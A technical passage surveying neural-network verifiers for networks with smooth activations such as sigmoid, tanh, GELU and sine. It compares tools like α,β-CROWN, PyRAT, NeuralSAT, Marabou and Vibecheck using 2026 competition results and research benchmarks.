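PyRAT (from the French research institute CEA-List) and CORA represent the possible values in a layer as a zonotope, which is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own unknown number between −1 and 1. A linear layer maps one zonotope exactly to another. Both tools approximate a curved operation with a single line plus an error term, which adds a new unknown to the zonotope. The upper and lower bounds are therefore parallel, whereas the two lines in α,β-CROWN may have different slopes.

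The network h(x) = sigmoid(x) + sigmoid(−x) from the first section shows what this representation preserves. For x in [−4, 4], one valid enclosure is

sigmoid(x) = 0.5 + 0.145x ± 0.100,

sigmoid(−x) = 0.5 − 0.145x ± 0.100.

Both expressions contain the same unknown x, which cancels in the sum and leaves 1 ± 0.20. Bound propagation reached this lower bound of 0.80. An analysis that kept only the range of each sigmoid, from 0.018 to 0.982, would get a lower bound of 0.036.

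Splitting the input reduces the error term quickly. On [−2, 2], the sigmoid stays within 0.041 of the line through its two endpoints. After a split at 0, a line with the same slope stays within 0.020 of the curve on [0, 2], and after another split at 1, the error on [0, 1] is under 0.004. When there are few inputs, splitting them can adequately replace splitting the sigmoid itself.

PyRAT's developers list ReLU, sigmoid, softmax and floor among its supported operations. PyRAT branches on the inputs for small networks and problems, using a heuristic called ReCIPH to choose which input to split, and on the ReLUs for larger ReLU networks. In 2025 its developers claimed completeness only for ReLU-based networks, which is consistent with how it branches.

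They also claim floating-point soundness, meaning that the computed bounds account for rounding errors. In 2026 they added "on CPU" to this claim, the same year the tool moved from a CPU machine to a GPU machine. A user who needs protection from rounding errors therefore needs to run PyRAT on a CPU, where it will probably be slower than its 2026 competition results suggest.

CORA splits inputs and neurons at the same time. It also works backwards from the property, using the enclosure of the outputs to compute which inputs could still lead to a violation. It then shrinks the input region to an enclosure of those inputs and repeats. In 2026, CORA entered two of the smooth benchmarks. It solved all 72 instances of the distribution-shift benchmark, whose network joins an image generator to a digit classifier and contains both ReLUs and sigmoids, but none of the 194 instances of NN4Sys, the set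 of database and video-streaming networks. Its team did not enter the object detector, the power-grid networks or the vision transformers, so the competition results don't show how CORA performs on sines or softmax.

### Splitting as a search over ReLU states

NeuralSAT uses the search method of SAT solvers, programs that look for true-or-false assignments satisfying a logical formula. *NeuralSAT* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) describes one true-or-false variable for each ReLU, which records whether its input is positive. The tool assigns some variables, works out which others must follow, and computes bounds on the network from those assignments. If the bounds rule out a violation, it adds a clause excluding that combination of assignments, so it won't explore the same conflict again.

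NeuralSAT's developers list sigmoid, tanh, exponentials, powers and softmax as supported, and the support they describe consists of computing lower and upper bounds for these operations. When the 2024 competition introduced networks with exponential and reciprocal layers, they added bounds for those. The search still branches on whether a neuron is active or inactive, and a sigmoid doesn't have these two states. When the network has few inputs, NeuralSAT splits input ranges instead. On a network with many inputs and only smooth activations, the search described in the paper would have no neurons to branch on.

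NeuralSAT needs no tuning, whereas α,β-CROWN can depend heavily on it. Duong and colleagues reran the 2024 benchmarks on one machine with 500 seconds per instance, using α,β-CROWN once with its competition settings and once with its defaults. On NN4Sys, α,β-CROWN solved all 194 instances with the competition settings but only 8 with the defaults, while NeuralSAT solved all 194. On the distribution-shift benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 72 instances with the competition settings and 68 with the defaults. The comparison comes from a competing team, but it used α,β-CROWN's own scripts and only left out the configuration file for the default runs. If α,β-CROWN fails on a new network, the cause may be its settings rather than the difficulty of the problem.

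NeuralSAT did worse on NN4Sys in the 2026 competition, completing 121 of 194 proofs, though the time limit there averaged under two minutes. Both competition reports list the same commit of its code, so the 2026 results are probably for the 2025 version.

### Star sets

NNV and its successor n2v use star sets. A star set consists of all points c + Va, where c is a fixed point, V is a fixed matrix and a is any vector that satisfies a given list of linear inequalities. A zonotope is the special case in which each entry of a can take any value between −1 and 1.

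Linear layers change only c and V. At a ReLU, the tool can split the star in two, one for each sign of the input, or enclose the ReLU approximately and keep a single star. Splitting is exact but can double the number of stars each time. For a sigmoid, only the approximate method is available. The tool adds a new unknown for the sigmoid's output, with inequalities that bound it between straight lines. To find the largest or smallest value of an output, the tool then solves a linear program, which usually takes longer than bound propagation.

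NNV first searches for counterexamples by running sample inputs. If it finds none, it tries a coarse enclosure, then a tighter one, and finally the exact analysis "when possible". The exact analysis is unavailable for smooth networks, and the developers describe no way to split a curve, so only the statistical mode remains if the tighter enclosure fails. This is consistent with the power-grid results, where NNV proved 16 instances and n2v proved 13, about as many as SuperSimple proved without branching.

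n2v is a rewrite of NNV in Python that works directly with PyTorch models. It proved all 64 true properties of the distribution-shift network, against 49 for NNV, and it needs no MATLAB licence.

nnenum also uses star sets, but only for ReLU networks. It did prove 22 instances of NN4Sys, a benchmark with eleven networks, presumably on some that have no sigmoid. Bright, from the University of Kent, uses bound propagation and activation splitting like α,β-CROWN, but only for fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks.

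### Abstraction refined by counterexamples

Marabou instead starts with a loose enclosure of each sigmoid and uses a solver to search for a point that fits all the enclosures and violates the property. If no such point exists, the property holds. If there is one, Marabou runs the network on the point's input values. If the network's output violates the property, the property fails. Otherwise, the point must give some sigmoid an output that the true function doesn't produce, so Marabou tightens the enclosure there and repeats the search.

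When a sigmoid's input lies in [0, 4], a verifier can use the chord between the curve's endpoints as a lower bound. The chord's height at z = 2 is 0.741, so the solver may return a point where the sigmoid's output is 0.75, although the true value is 0.881. To exclude that point, the verifier replaces the chord with two shorter ones that meet the curve at z = 2. This requires a case split because each chord is valid only on its own side. If the false output were above the curve, the verifier could exclude it by adding a tangent line, without a split. The verifier therefore refines only the sigmoids for which the solver returns a false output, and there may be only a few of these in a large network.

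The Marabou team proposed the distribution-shift benchmark. Marabou came fourth of eight in the 2024 competition but did not enter in 2025 or 2026. Its 2023 results on vision transformers turned out to be unsound, so its support for softmax needs rechecking. VeriNet, an older verifier from Imperial College London, bounds sigmoid and tanh networks and refines the bounds by splitting neurons. It was also absent in 2025 and 2026. Comparing either tool with current verifiers would require running it on the 2026 benchmarks.

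### Vibecheck

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck finished second in its first competition. The same research group's nnenum, which dates from 2020 or earlier, finished eleventh.

Vibecheck's developers say it uses bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming, tuned slopes for ReLU relaxations and a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a GPU. These methods are established, except for the GPU solver, which the developers call "maybe new". Vibecheck's main contribution is combining them in one program.

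Vibecheck handles a wide range of smooth operations. In 2026 it proved properties of networks with sigmoids, of the power-grid networks with sines and squares, and of vision transformers with products and softmax. On the transformers it proved 111 of 200 instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The benchmark excludes images that basic bound propagation easily verifies, so Vibecheck must do more than a single pass of it. But the developers mention tuned slopes only for ReLU, and they do not specify how the tool encloses a sigmoid or whether its branch-and-bound solver can split one. The transformers also contain ReLUs, and splitting those might account for the result.

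Vibecheck received no penalties in either track. This is limited evidence that its proofs for smooth networks are correct, because 359 of its 483 proofs on the five main smooth benchmarks came from three benchmarks where no tool found a counterexample that could have exposed a false proof. The power-grid and distribution-shift benchmarks provide somewhat better evidence, because Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN found the same number of counterexamples there.

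### The 2026 ranking

The table gives the regular-track scores that Ladner and colleagues report, out of a possible 2,400. The next column adds up each tool's reported proofs on the 607 instances in five benchmarks with smooth operations: distribution shift, NN4Sys, the object detector, the power grid and the vision transformers.

| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs on smooth benchmarks | External licence or restriction |
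|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 509 | Gurobi, for some benchmarks |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 483 | Gurobi |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 381 | closed source, free for academic research |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 357 | Gurobi |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 96 | MATLAB |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 64 | MATLAB |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 0 | Gurobi |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 134 | none |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 104 | none |
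| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 264 | Gurobi, optional |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 22 | Gurobi, optional |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 0 | none |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 0 | none |

The organisers' overview lists no licence for Vibecheck or Bright, but both teams mention Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, in their own descriptions.

The ranking is a fair guide for smooth networks only for the first four places. Bright came seventh without entering any of the five benchmarks. n2v came eighth, but it has the most proofs after the top four, excluding ACT, whose total includes the 200 doubtful proofs on the vision transformers.

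Even among the leaders, most of the differences in score came from benchmarks without smooth operations. Vibecheck finished 65 points behind α,β-CROWN, and 39 of those came from traffic-sign classifiers with binary activations. It trailed by 17 points on the smooth benchmarks. NeuralSAT lost third place to PyRAT by 88 points. It scored 0 on a set of small ReLU text classifiers because of 86 penalties, and would have earned about 89 points there without them.

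### Choosing a tool

1. List the operations in the exported ONNX file, including any that belong to the property. Some can be removed first. A softmax at the very end of a classifier doesn't change which class has the highest score, so a robustness property can use the scores before it. A final sigmoid with a threshold of 0.5 is equivalent to a threshold of 0 on its input.

2. Rule out tools by operation. If any smooth operation remains, nnenum and Bright are out. For GELU, α,β-CROWN is the only documented choice. For sines, start with α,β-CROWN or Vibecheck. For softmax inside the network, PyRAT and NeuralSAT are also candidates. If sigmoids are the only smooth operations, CORA and n2v join the list.

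3. Count the inputs that vary. Cutting each of ten inputs once gives 1,024 boxes, which any of the input-splitting tools can process, but twenty inputs give about a million. With few inputs, PyRAT, NeuralSAT, CORA and α,β-CROWN are all reasonable. With hundreds or thousands, α,β-CROWN has the clearest advantage, especially if the network has no ReLUs to split. If it does have ReLUs, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT are worth trying as well.

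4. Check the licence. n2v is fully open source and needs no commercial software. α,β-CROWN needs Gurobi only for certain benchmarks. A company cannot rely on PyRAT's free licence, which covers academic research, and CORA and NNV both require MATLAB.

5. Run the tool on a single input with a very small epsilon, such as a thousandth of the intended one. A proof shows that the tool can read and bound the whole network. An error message about an unsupported operation at this stage is much cheaper than a night of timeouts. For α,β-CROWN, start from the competition settings for the most similar benchmark rather than the defaults.

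## Image classifiers with sigmoid, tanh, sine and GELU activations

The 2026 competition had no benchmark with tanh or GELU, so results on classifiers built entirely from smooth activations come from research papers. The main set of instances, which Shi and colleagues used to test GenBaB, has 100 for each of twelve networks. α,β-CROWN proved 271 of the 1,200 instances without branching and 558 with it. The other 642 were unresolved at the time limit.

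### Twelve networks for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. All twelve classifiers are fully connected, and a name such as 4×100 means four layers with 100 neurons in each. Shi and colleagues trained them adversarially, using a seven-step PGD attack to change each image by up to 1/255 per pixel value and training the network to classify the altered image correctly. They argue that networks without such training are so easy to fool that proofs are possible only at a much smaller epsilon.

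Every instance is a robustness property with epsilon 1/255. Shi and colleagues filtered the instances much as for the competition's vision transformers. They removed those that bound propagation could prove without tuning its linear relaxations and those that a PGD attack could falsify, then kept the first 100 of the rest for each network. Each run had a limit of 300 seconds on one GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017.

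In the table below, "bounds only" means α,β-CROWN with tuned lines and no branching. The last column gives the instances that branching proved as a share of those that the bounds left open.

| Network | Bounds only | With branching | Unsolved | Share of the remainder proved by branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 28 | 58 | 42 | 42% |
| Sigmoid 4×500 | 16 | 24 | 76 | 10% |
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 43 | 64 | 36 | 37% |
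| Sigmoid 6×200 | 39 | 50 | 50 | 18% |
| Tanh 4×100 | 25 | 49 | 51 | 32% |
| Tanh 6×100 | 6 | 10 | 90 | 4% |
| Sine 4×100 | 4 | 60 | 40 | 58% |
| Sine 4×200 | 2 | 35 | 65 | 34% |
| Sine 4×500 | 4 | 22 | 78 | 19% |
| GELU 4×100 | 44 | 82 | 18 | 68% |
| GELU 4×200 | 33 | 65 | 35 | 48% |
| GELU 4×500 | 27 | 39 | 61 | 16% |

The unsolved share ranges from 18% to 90%. Some of the unsolved instances may have counterexamples that the PGD attack missed, and a sound verifier could never prove those. The filter removed all the easy proofs, so the success rate on ordinary test images would be higher.

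The three sine networks gained the most, going from 10 proofs to 117 in total. A single pair of lines encloses a sine very loosely when the interval contains both a peak and a trough, and a few well-placed cuts remove most of the slack. But sine classifiers are rare in practice. Researchers proposed the activation for networks that represent images and three-dimensional scenes, so these three networks are mainly a stress test for the method.

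The table is good evidence of what branching adds to α,β-CROWN, because the two columns of counts use the same bounds and differ only in the search. It is much weaker evidence of how α,β-CROWN compares with other tools. PRIMA, which bounds groups of neurons jointly but doesn't branch, proved none of the 600 sigmoid and tanh instances and doesn't support sine or GELU. VeriNet branches on sigmoid and tanh, but it needs a commercial solver licence for networks of this size, and the vendor refused Shi and colleagues an academic one. Shi and colleagues also had no code for the version of Marabou that refines sigmoids.

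### Wider networks and larger changes

When the layers grew from 100 to 500 neurons, the number of proofs fell from 82 to 39 for GELU, from 60 to 22 for sine and from 58 to 24 for sigmoid. The contribution of branching fell even faster. It settled about two thirds of the cases that the bounds had left open on the narrow GELU network, but only about a sixth on the wide one. A wider network has more neurons with curved activations, each of which adds some slack to the bounds, so one split removes a smaller share of the total slack. Each new bound also takes longer to compute.

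Even so, branching makes it possible to verify much larger networks for some activations. Shi and colleagues suggest measuring how large a network can get before a method proves fewer than 20 of the 100 instances. For sine, branching still proves at least 20 at 4×500, while the bounds alone prove only 4 at 4×100.

The effect of depth is less clear. With two extra layers, the tanh count fell from 49 to 10, but the sigmoid count rose from 58 to 64. Each network has its own filtered set of images, so the small sigmoid increase means little, but the tanh drop is too large to dismiss for that reason.

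Network size alone is a poor predictor of verification results across architectures. Shi and colleagues also trained a GELU version of a small ResNet, a convolutional network in which shortcuts carry a block's input past the block. With perturbations of up to 2/255, branching raised the number of proofs from 24 to 74. They report neither the total number of instances for this network nor an attack-based upper bound on how many could be proved. If the usual cap of 100 instances applied, about a quarter remained unproved, a better result than on either of the two wider fully connected GELU networks.

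They also tried larger epsilons on 4×100 networks. Each cell gives the proofs without and with branching.

| Activation | Epsilon 1/255 | Epsilon 2/255 | Epsilon 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 → 58 | 33 → 56 | 16 → 37 |
| Tanh | 25 → 49 | 15 → 26 | 11 → 19 |
| Sine | 4 → 60 | 11 → 65 | 2 → 22 |
| GELU | 44 → 82 | 39 → 65 | 34 → 35 |

The filter depends on epsilon, so the columns probably cover different images, which would explain why sine rises from 60 to 65. For a fixed network and image, any proof at 2/255 also covers 1/255, so the larger epsilon is not easier to verify.

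At an epsilon of 8/255, branching verified only one more GELU instance than the bounds alone, but it more than doubled the sigmoid count. Shi and colleagues do not explain the difference. GELU has the highest count in the table at 1/255 but gains the least from branching at 8/255, so a good result at a small epsilon does not predict how the same kind of network will do at a larger one.

With branching, the tool completes somewhat more proofs as the time limit increases, whereas without it the tool proves everything it can early in the 300 seconds. A current GPU would process more subproblems in the same time, so the same algorithm could probably prove somewhat more today than these counts show.

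### Which neuron to cut, and where

Shi and colleagues measured the effects of GenBaB's neuron score (Bound Propagation with Shortcuts, or BBPS) and its precomputed split points separately. They first ran a basic version that used the older BaBSR score, adapted to curved functions, and always split intervals in the middle. They then replaced the BaBSR score with BBPS, and finally replaced the midpoints with the precomputed split points. The table totals their counts by activation.

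| Activation (instances) | No branching | Basic branching | With BBPS | With BBPS and precomputed split points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid (400) | 126 | 138 | 193 | 196 |
| Tanh (200) | 31 | 42 | 58 | 59 |
| Sine (300) | 10 | 24 | 111 | 117 |
| GELU (300) | 104 | 157 | 169 | 186 |
| All (1,200) | 271 | 361 | 531 | 558 |

Most of the gain comes from the choice of neuron. Basic branching added 90 proofs, choosing neurons with the better score (BBPS) added another 170, and better split points added 27. On the 4×100 sine network, basic branching reached only 9 proofs, while BBPS with splits at the midpoint reached 56. A tool that can split sine neurons but chooses them badly would therefore do almost as poorly on this network as one that can't split them.

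The split points matter mainly for GELU, which accounts for 17 of the 27 extra proofs. This is probably because GELU bends near zero and is nearly straight far from it, so splitting a lopsided interval at its midpoint often helps little. For example, splitting [−1, 5] at its midpoint, 2, leaves the whole bend in the left piece. The total area between the upper and lower lines is then about 1.7, compared with about 0.6 after a split at 0.

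On the widest GELU network, the refinements did not increase the number of instances proved. Basic branching proved 39, BBPS with middle cuts proved 36, and the full method proved 39.

BBPS also makes little difference on ReLU networks. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 instances for a small convolutional ReLU network, α,β-CROWN proved 45.6% with BaBSR and 46.0% with BBPS. For neurons whose main score is close to zero, current tools add a backup score based on the height of the ReLU's upper line. With this backup, both versions proved 46.2%. Shi and colleagues have no equivalent backup for curved functions and leave designing one to future work.

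BBPS has changed little since it first appeared. The workshop paper *Formal Verification for Neural Networks with General Nonlinearities via Branch-and-Bound* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2023) already used it on sigmoid, tanh and sine networks. *Closing the Loop* (2026), on neural networks in feedback systems, still presents BBPS as the way to choose which neurons to branch on when the activation is a sigmoid, tanh or GELU. For ReLU networks, it describes a more careful default in α,β-CROWN, where BaBSR shortlists neurons and a second heuristic selects among them.

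### Older networks for handwritten digits

The CIFAR-10 set allows almost no comparison between tools, but an older set of eight sigmoid and tanh networks for MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, does. Shi and colleagues took the networks and settings from the 2022 paper that introduced PRIMA. They used the first 100 test images without removing easy ones, so the results are closer to what a user would see. The last column gives the number of images on which a PGD attack failed, which is the most that any sound verifier could prove. Epsilon is on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 0.015 is a little under 4/255.

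| Network | Epsilon | DeepPoly | PRIMA | VeriNet | Marabou | Plain CROWN | Tuned lines | With branching | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 0.015 | 30 | 53 | 65 | 65 | 53 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 0.012 | 43 | 73 | 81 | 75 | 63 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| Sigmoid 9×100 | 0.015 | 38 | 56 | 56 | 96 (doubtful) | 49 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Sigmoid, convolutional | 0.014 | 30 | 51 | – | 63 | 65 | 84 | 92 | 97 |
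| Tanh 6×100 | 0.006 | 38 | 61 | 31 | – | 18 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| Tanh 6×200 | 0.002 | 39 | 68 | 30 | – | 24 | 72 | 78 | 97 |
| Tanh 9×100 | 0.006 | 18 | 52 | 16 | – | 44 | 58 | 59 | 96 |
| Tanh, convolutional | 0.005 | 16 | 30 | – | – | 55 | 69 | 75 | 98 |

The three columns just before the attack limit show results for versions of one tool: plain bound propagation, bound propagation with tuned lines, and GenBaB. The figures for DeepPoly, PRIMA and Marabou come from earlier papers, while VeriNet's come from a new run, so machines and running times differ between columns.

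Over all eight networks, plain bound propagation proved 371 instances. Tuning the linear bounds raised this to 553, and branching added only 32 more, for a total of 585. Attacks found no counterexample for 766 instances, and GenBaB proved 76% of these. The share ranged from 61% on the tanh 9×100 network to 95% on the convolutional sigmoid network.

The choice of lines matters a great deal even without tuning. DeepPoly and plain CROWN both propagate bounds using fixed lines, and researchers regard them as equivalent on ReLU networks, but they draw different lines around a sigmoid or tanh. On the convolutional tanh network, DeepPoly proved 16 instances and CROWN proved 55, while on tanh 6×100 DeepPoly proved 38 and CROWN proved 18. A "bound propagation" result on a smooth network is therefore hard to interpret unless the relaxation is known.

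VeriNet matched or beat α,β-CROWN's tuned linear bounds on two of the three sigmoid networks. On tanh, it proved at most half as many instances as GenBaB and far fewer than PRIMA, which doesn't branch. Being able to split a curve is clearly not enough to make up for loose bounds.

The tanh networks also have much smaller epsilons than the sigmoid ones, at similar or lower counts. Tanh has a slope of 1 at zero, compared with 1/4 for sigmoid, so with comparable weights a change in the input grows faster from layer to layer in a tanh network. Training can adjust the weights to offset this, so the difference in slope is probably only part of the reason.

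On sigmoid 9×100 and tanh 6×100, branching proved no instances beyond those already proved with the tuned lines, although the attack had found no counterexample for 30 and 29 of the remaining instances, respectively. On tanh 9×100, it added one proof. Shi and colleagues explain that the bounds on these instances are typically too loose before the search begins, possibly because the networks were not trained for robustness.

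The first half of that explanation fits how GenBaB works, because if the intervals in the later layers start out very wide, each split narrows one of them and leaves the rest unchanged. The part about training is a conjecture, and Shi and colleagues report no test of it, such as training the same architecture robustly and verifying it again. The tanh 6×100 network for CIFAR-10 did have adversarial training, and branching still settled only 4% of the remaining cases, so robust training does not guarantee success. In such cases, tighter initial bounds are more promising than a longer time limit.

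Marabou reportedly verified 96 images on the sigmoid 9×100 network, but at most 92 can be verified because the attack found counterexamples for the rest. If the Marabou team used the same network, images and epsilon, at least four of its 96 proofs are wrong. Zhou and colleagues, who built the benchmark with hidden counterexamples, also reported the discrepancy.

The comparison doesn't identify the faulty proofs or their cause. Marabou's other three figures are below their limits, but this is only weak evidence that they are correct, because a tool can make many false claims before its total exceeds the limit. The error does not discredit the idea of refining a sigmoid's enclosure only where its looseness allows a false counterexample. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) found that enclosing the sigmoids in fine piecewise-linear bounds from the start was much slower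 than refining the bounds as needed.

### Better lines for smooth activations

Work from 2026 has improved the initial bounds more than the branching. It uses different networks, so its counts are not directly comparable with GenBaB's, but some of it includes results with α,β-CROWN's bounds for comparison.

*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) presents SLiR, a method that computes bounding lines for almost any activation function. Earlier tools need a separate, hand-derived rule for each function. SLiR starts from a slope m and shifts the line up or down until it touches the curve without crossing it. For a lower line on [l, u], the intercept is the minimum of f(x) − mx over the interval. Every slope yields a valid line this way, so the verifier can tune the slope without risking a false proof.

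For a sigmoid, an exact formula gives the minimum. It lies either at an end of the interval or at a point where the curve has slope m. The sigmoid's slope is s(1 − s), where s is its value, so those points have

s = 1/2 ± √(1/4 − m).

With m = 0.145 on [−4, 4], the two values of s are about 0.18 and 0.82, at x = −1.54 and x = 1.54. The smallest of the four candidates is 0.400, at x = −1.54. This gives the lower line 0.145x + 0.400 from the two-sigmoid example in the first section.

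No such formula exists for GELU. SLiR instead uses a known limit on the curve's steepness to enclose it once between two piecewise-linear functions, then shifts lines against those functions. It also restricts the slope to the range that can produce a tight line. Without that restriction, the number of proofs on one test network fell from 32 to 25.

SLiR brings almost no improvement on sigmoid and tanh networks. Kern and colleagues tested one MNIST network of each type, with six layers of 500 neurons, on 100 images at epsilon 8/255. After tuning, α,β-CROWN's bounds and the exact version of SLiR each proved 33 sigmoid instances. On tanh, α,β-CROWN's bounds proved 20 and SLiR proved 21. Before tuning, SLiR's lines had proved 16 tanh instances and α,β-CROWN's had proved 10, but tuning removed most of the difference. SLiR also took longer, about 5,000 seconds per network compared with 3,200 to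 3,600 for α,β-CROWN.

The differences are larger for newer activations. The table shows results for convolutional networks, each tested on 100 images, with epsilon 8/255 for MNIST and 1/255 for CIFAR-10. Swish is x · sigmoid(x), Mish is x · tanh(ln(1 + eˣ)) and LiSHT is x · tanh(x). None of the methods in the table uses branching.

| Activation | MNIST: α,β-CROWN's bounds | MNIST: SLiR | MNIST: attack limit | CIFAR-10: α,β-CROWN's bounds | CIFAR-10: SLiR | CIFAR-10: attack limit |
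|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 70 | 75 | 92 | 14 | 21 | 60 |
| Swish | 47 | 76 | 86 | 5 | 23 | 61 |
| Mish | 6 | 66 | 92 | 1 | 20 | 60 |
| LiSHT | 9 | 86 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 56 |

α,β-CROWN has a dedicated relaxation for GELU, and there SLiR's lead is modest. The tool breaks Mish into a long chain of simpler operations and bounds each in turn, which loses precision at every link and takes far longer. The CIFAR-10 network with Mish took it about 77,000 seconds for the whole set, four times as long as SLiR. Someone whose network uses Mish or Swish should therefore not take a failure of α,β-CROWN as a sign that the property is out of reach.

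Two older methods that compute good fixed lines, SOL and LinSyn, proved 73 and 72 of the MNIST GELU instances without any tuning, while α,β-CROWN proved 70 with tuning. α,β-CROWN's GELU lines can therefore be improved, and GenBaB's branching on GELU networks may partly be making up for their looseness. Kern and colleagues did not combine SLiR with branching. GenBaB accepts any linear relaxation, so the two could in principle be combined, although GenBaB's split points would need to be recomputed for the new lines.

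Large networks remain hard to verify even with better bounding lines. The CIFAR-10 networks here have over 5,000 hidden neurons, more than twice as many as GenBaB's largest fully connected ones. On the GELU network, SLiR proved 20 of a possible 60 instances before tuning and 21 after. It proved none of the 56 instances on the LiSHT network.

Another approach is to bound several neurons jointly. In the two-sigmoid example, a joint bound could express the identity that separate lines miss. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) adds joint bounds to Marabou for groups of two or three neurons, selected using a score adapted from BBPS. On an MNIST classifier that mixes sigmoids with leaky ReLUs, this raised the number of instances Marabou solved from 18 to 27 out of 36. Generating joint bounds for nearly all neurons took more time and solved only 18.

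The evidence is limited because all 36 instances use the same image, with epsilons from 0.02 to 0.08. The 27 solved instances took 22 seconds on average, while the other nine had no answer within a limit of nearly four hours. As with the two MNIST networks on which GenBaB's branching added nothing, good first bounds make some instances easy, and searching within the time limit helps little with the rest.

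## Competition networks that mix ReLU with sigmoid

Three VNN-COMP benchmarks list sigmoids as their only smooth operation, alongside many ReLUs: distribution shift (dist-shift in the result tables), NN4Sys and the object detector (YOLO). In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 332 of their 338 instances. NeuralSAT, which cannot split sigmoids, solved as many instances as α,β-CROWN on distribution shift and came within two on the object detector. The sigmoids are therefore probably not the main obstacle to verifying these networks.

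### The sigmoid classifier of 2021

In the first VNN-COMP, in 2020, teams ran their own tools and reported the results. In 2021 the organisers ran the tools on standard hardware, as Bak, Liu and Johnson report in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021). One of that year's nine benchmarks included a classifier that used only sigmoid activations. The team behind ERAN, a verifier developed mainly at ETH Zurich, contributed the benchmark to see how the choice of activation affects what verifiers can prove.

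The benchmark paired a ReLU network with eight hidden layers of 200 neurons and a sigmoid network with six. Both classified MNIST digits, and neither was trained for robustness. Each came with 36 correctly classified images and a limit of five minutes per image. The benchmark was a poor comparison of the two activations because the sigmoid network was shallower and had a smaller epsilon (0.012 against 0.015).

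Eight of the twelve tools entered the benchmark, but only α,β-CROWN, ERAN, VeriNet and DNNF listed sigmoid as a supported operation. DNNF only searched for counterexamples, so only the other three could prove anything about the sigmoid network. α,β-CROWN could bound a sigmoid but not split one, because GenBaB didn't exist yet. Tools without sigmoid support, such as OVAL, could still earn points on the ReLU network. The benchmark score combined both networks, so it doesn't measure how well a tool handled sigmoids.

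The sigmoid 6×200 network in the previous section's MNIST results is a better guide. It has the same size and epsilon and comes from the same research group, so it is probably the same network. There, VeriNet came within two verified images of α,β-CROWN with branching.

Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 competition had a classifier built only from sigmoids or tanh. This may be because of who takes part, since teams propose the benchmarks and ERAN no longer competes. The α,β-CROWN team, which has the most developed method for smooth operations, proposed vision transformers as its test of general nonlinearities. Most of the remaining sigmoids are in networks from applications that someone wanted to verify.

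### Results by tool

The table shows the number of solved instances, including both proofs and counterexamples. The 2025 figures are from Kaulen and colleagues, and the 2026 figures are from Ladner and colleagues. A 0 means the team entered the benchmark but has no solved instances in the results. A dash means the team did not enter that benchmark or did not compete that year.

| Tool | Distribution shift (72), 2025 | 2026 | NN4Sys (194), 2025 | 2026 | Object detector (72), 2025 | 2026 |
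|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 72 | 72 | 194 | 194 | 61 | 66 |
| Vibecheck | – | 72 | – | 184 | – | 64 |
| NeuralSAT | 72 | 72 | 120 | 121 | 52 | 64 |
| PyRAT | 71 | 72 | 40 | 163 | 40 | 50 |
| CORA | 72 | 72 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| n2v | – | 72 | – | 37 | – | 0 |
| NNV | 54 | 57 | 17 | 31 | 71 (doubtful) | 0 |
| SuperSimple | – | 61 | – | 26 | – | 8 |
| nnenum | – | – | 22 | 22 | – | – |

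Only the distribution-shift benchmark has known counterexamples, seven in 2025 and eight in 2026. Everything else in the table is a claimed proof.

SuperSimple relies on bounds without branching. In 2026 it proved 53 of the 64 true properties on distribution shift, but only 13% of the instances on NN4Sys and 11% on the object detector.

### When a sigmoid can be removed

A sigmoid always increases with its input, so one at the very end of a network often makes verification no harder. If the property is sigmoid(z) < 0.7, the verifier can prove z < ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847 instead, without having to bound the sigmoid. The same works for comparing two outputs, because sigmoid(a) < sigmoid(b) exactly when a < b.

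A final sigmoid can't be removed by restating the property in terms of the sigmoid's inputs when the property does arithmetic on the outputs. For example, a property might require two outputs to differ by at most 0.1. Inputs of 0 and 1 give sigmoid values 0.23 apart, while inputs of 5 and 6 give values only 0.004 apart, so no single limit on the difference between the inputs is equivalent to the property. A sigmoid in the middle of a network can't be removed this way either, because later layers combine its output with others.

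### Distribution shift

Here the sigmoids are in the middle. The usual robustness property lets every pixel change independently by up to epsilon, which is a poor model of snow, fog or a slanted digit. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, instead train a second network, a generator G, to produce realistic variations of an image x. The set of images to check is

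S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }.

The vector z controls the variation, and δ limits the size of z. The functions μ and σ are also networks, which give the mean and spread of the variations that suit the image x. Since x is fixed during verification, their outputs are constants. Joining the generator to the classifier turns the task into the standard one of proving that the joined network outputs the correct class for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ.

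The competition's version uses MNIST digits and one variation, a shear, which slants the digit. The overview table lists 792 inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the other 8 are presumably the entries of z, and only those vary. Such generators usually end in a layer of sigmoids that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. With one sigmoid per pixel, the joined network has 784 of them between the generator's ReLUs and the classifier's.

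**Why Wu and colleagues needed a new method.** Earlier work on verification with generators assumed that both networks were piecewise-linear, which ruled out most image generators. Verifiers that did accept sigmoids enclosed each one only once, and many could not continue if the proof failed with those enclosures.

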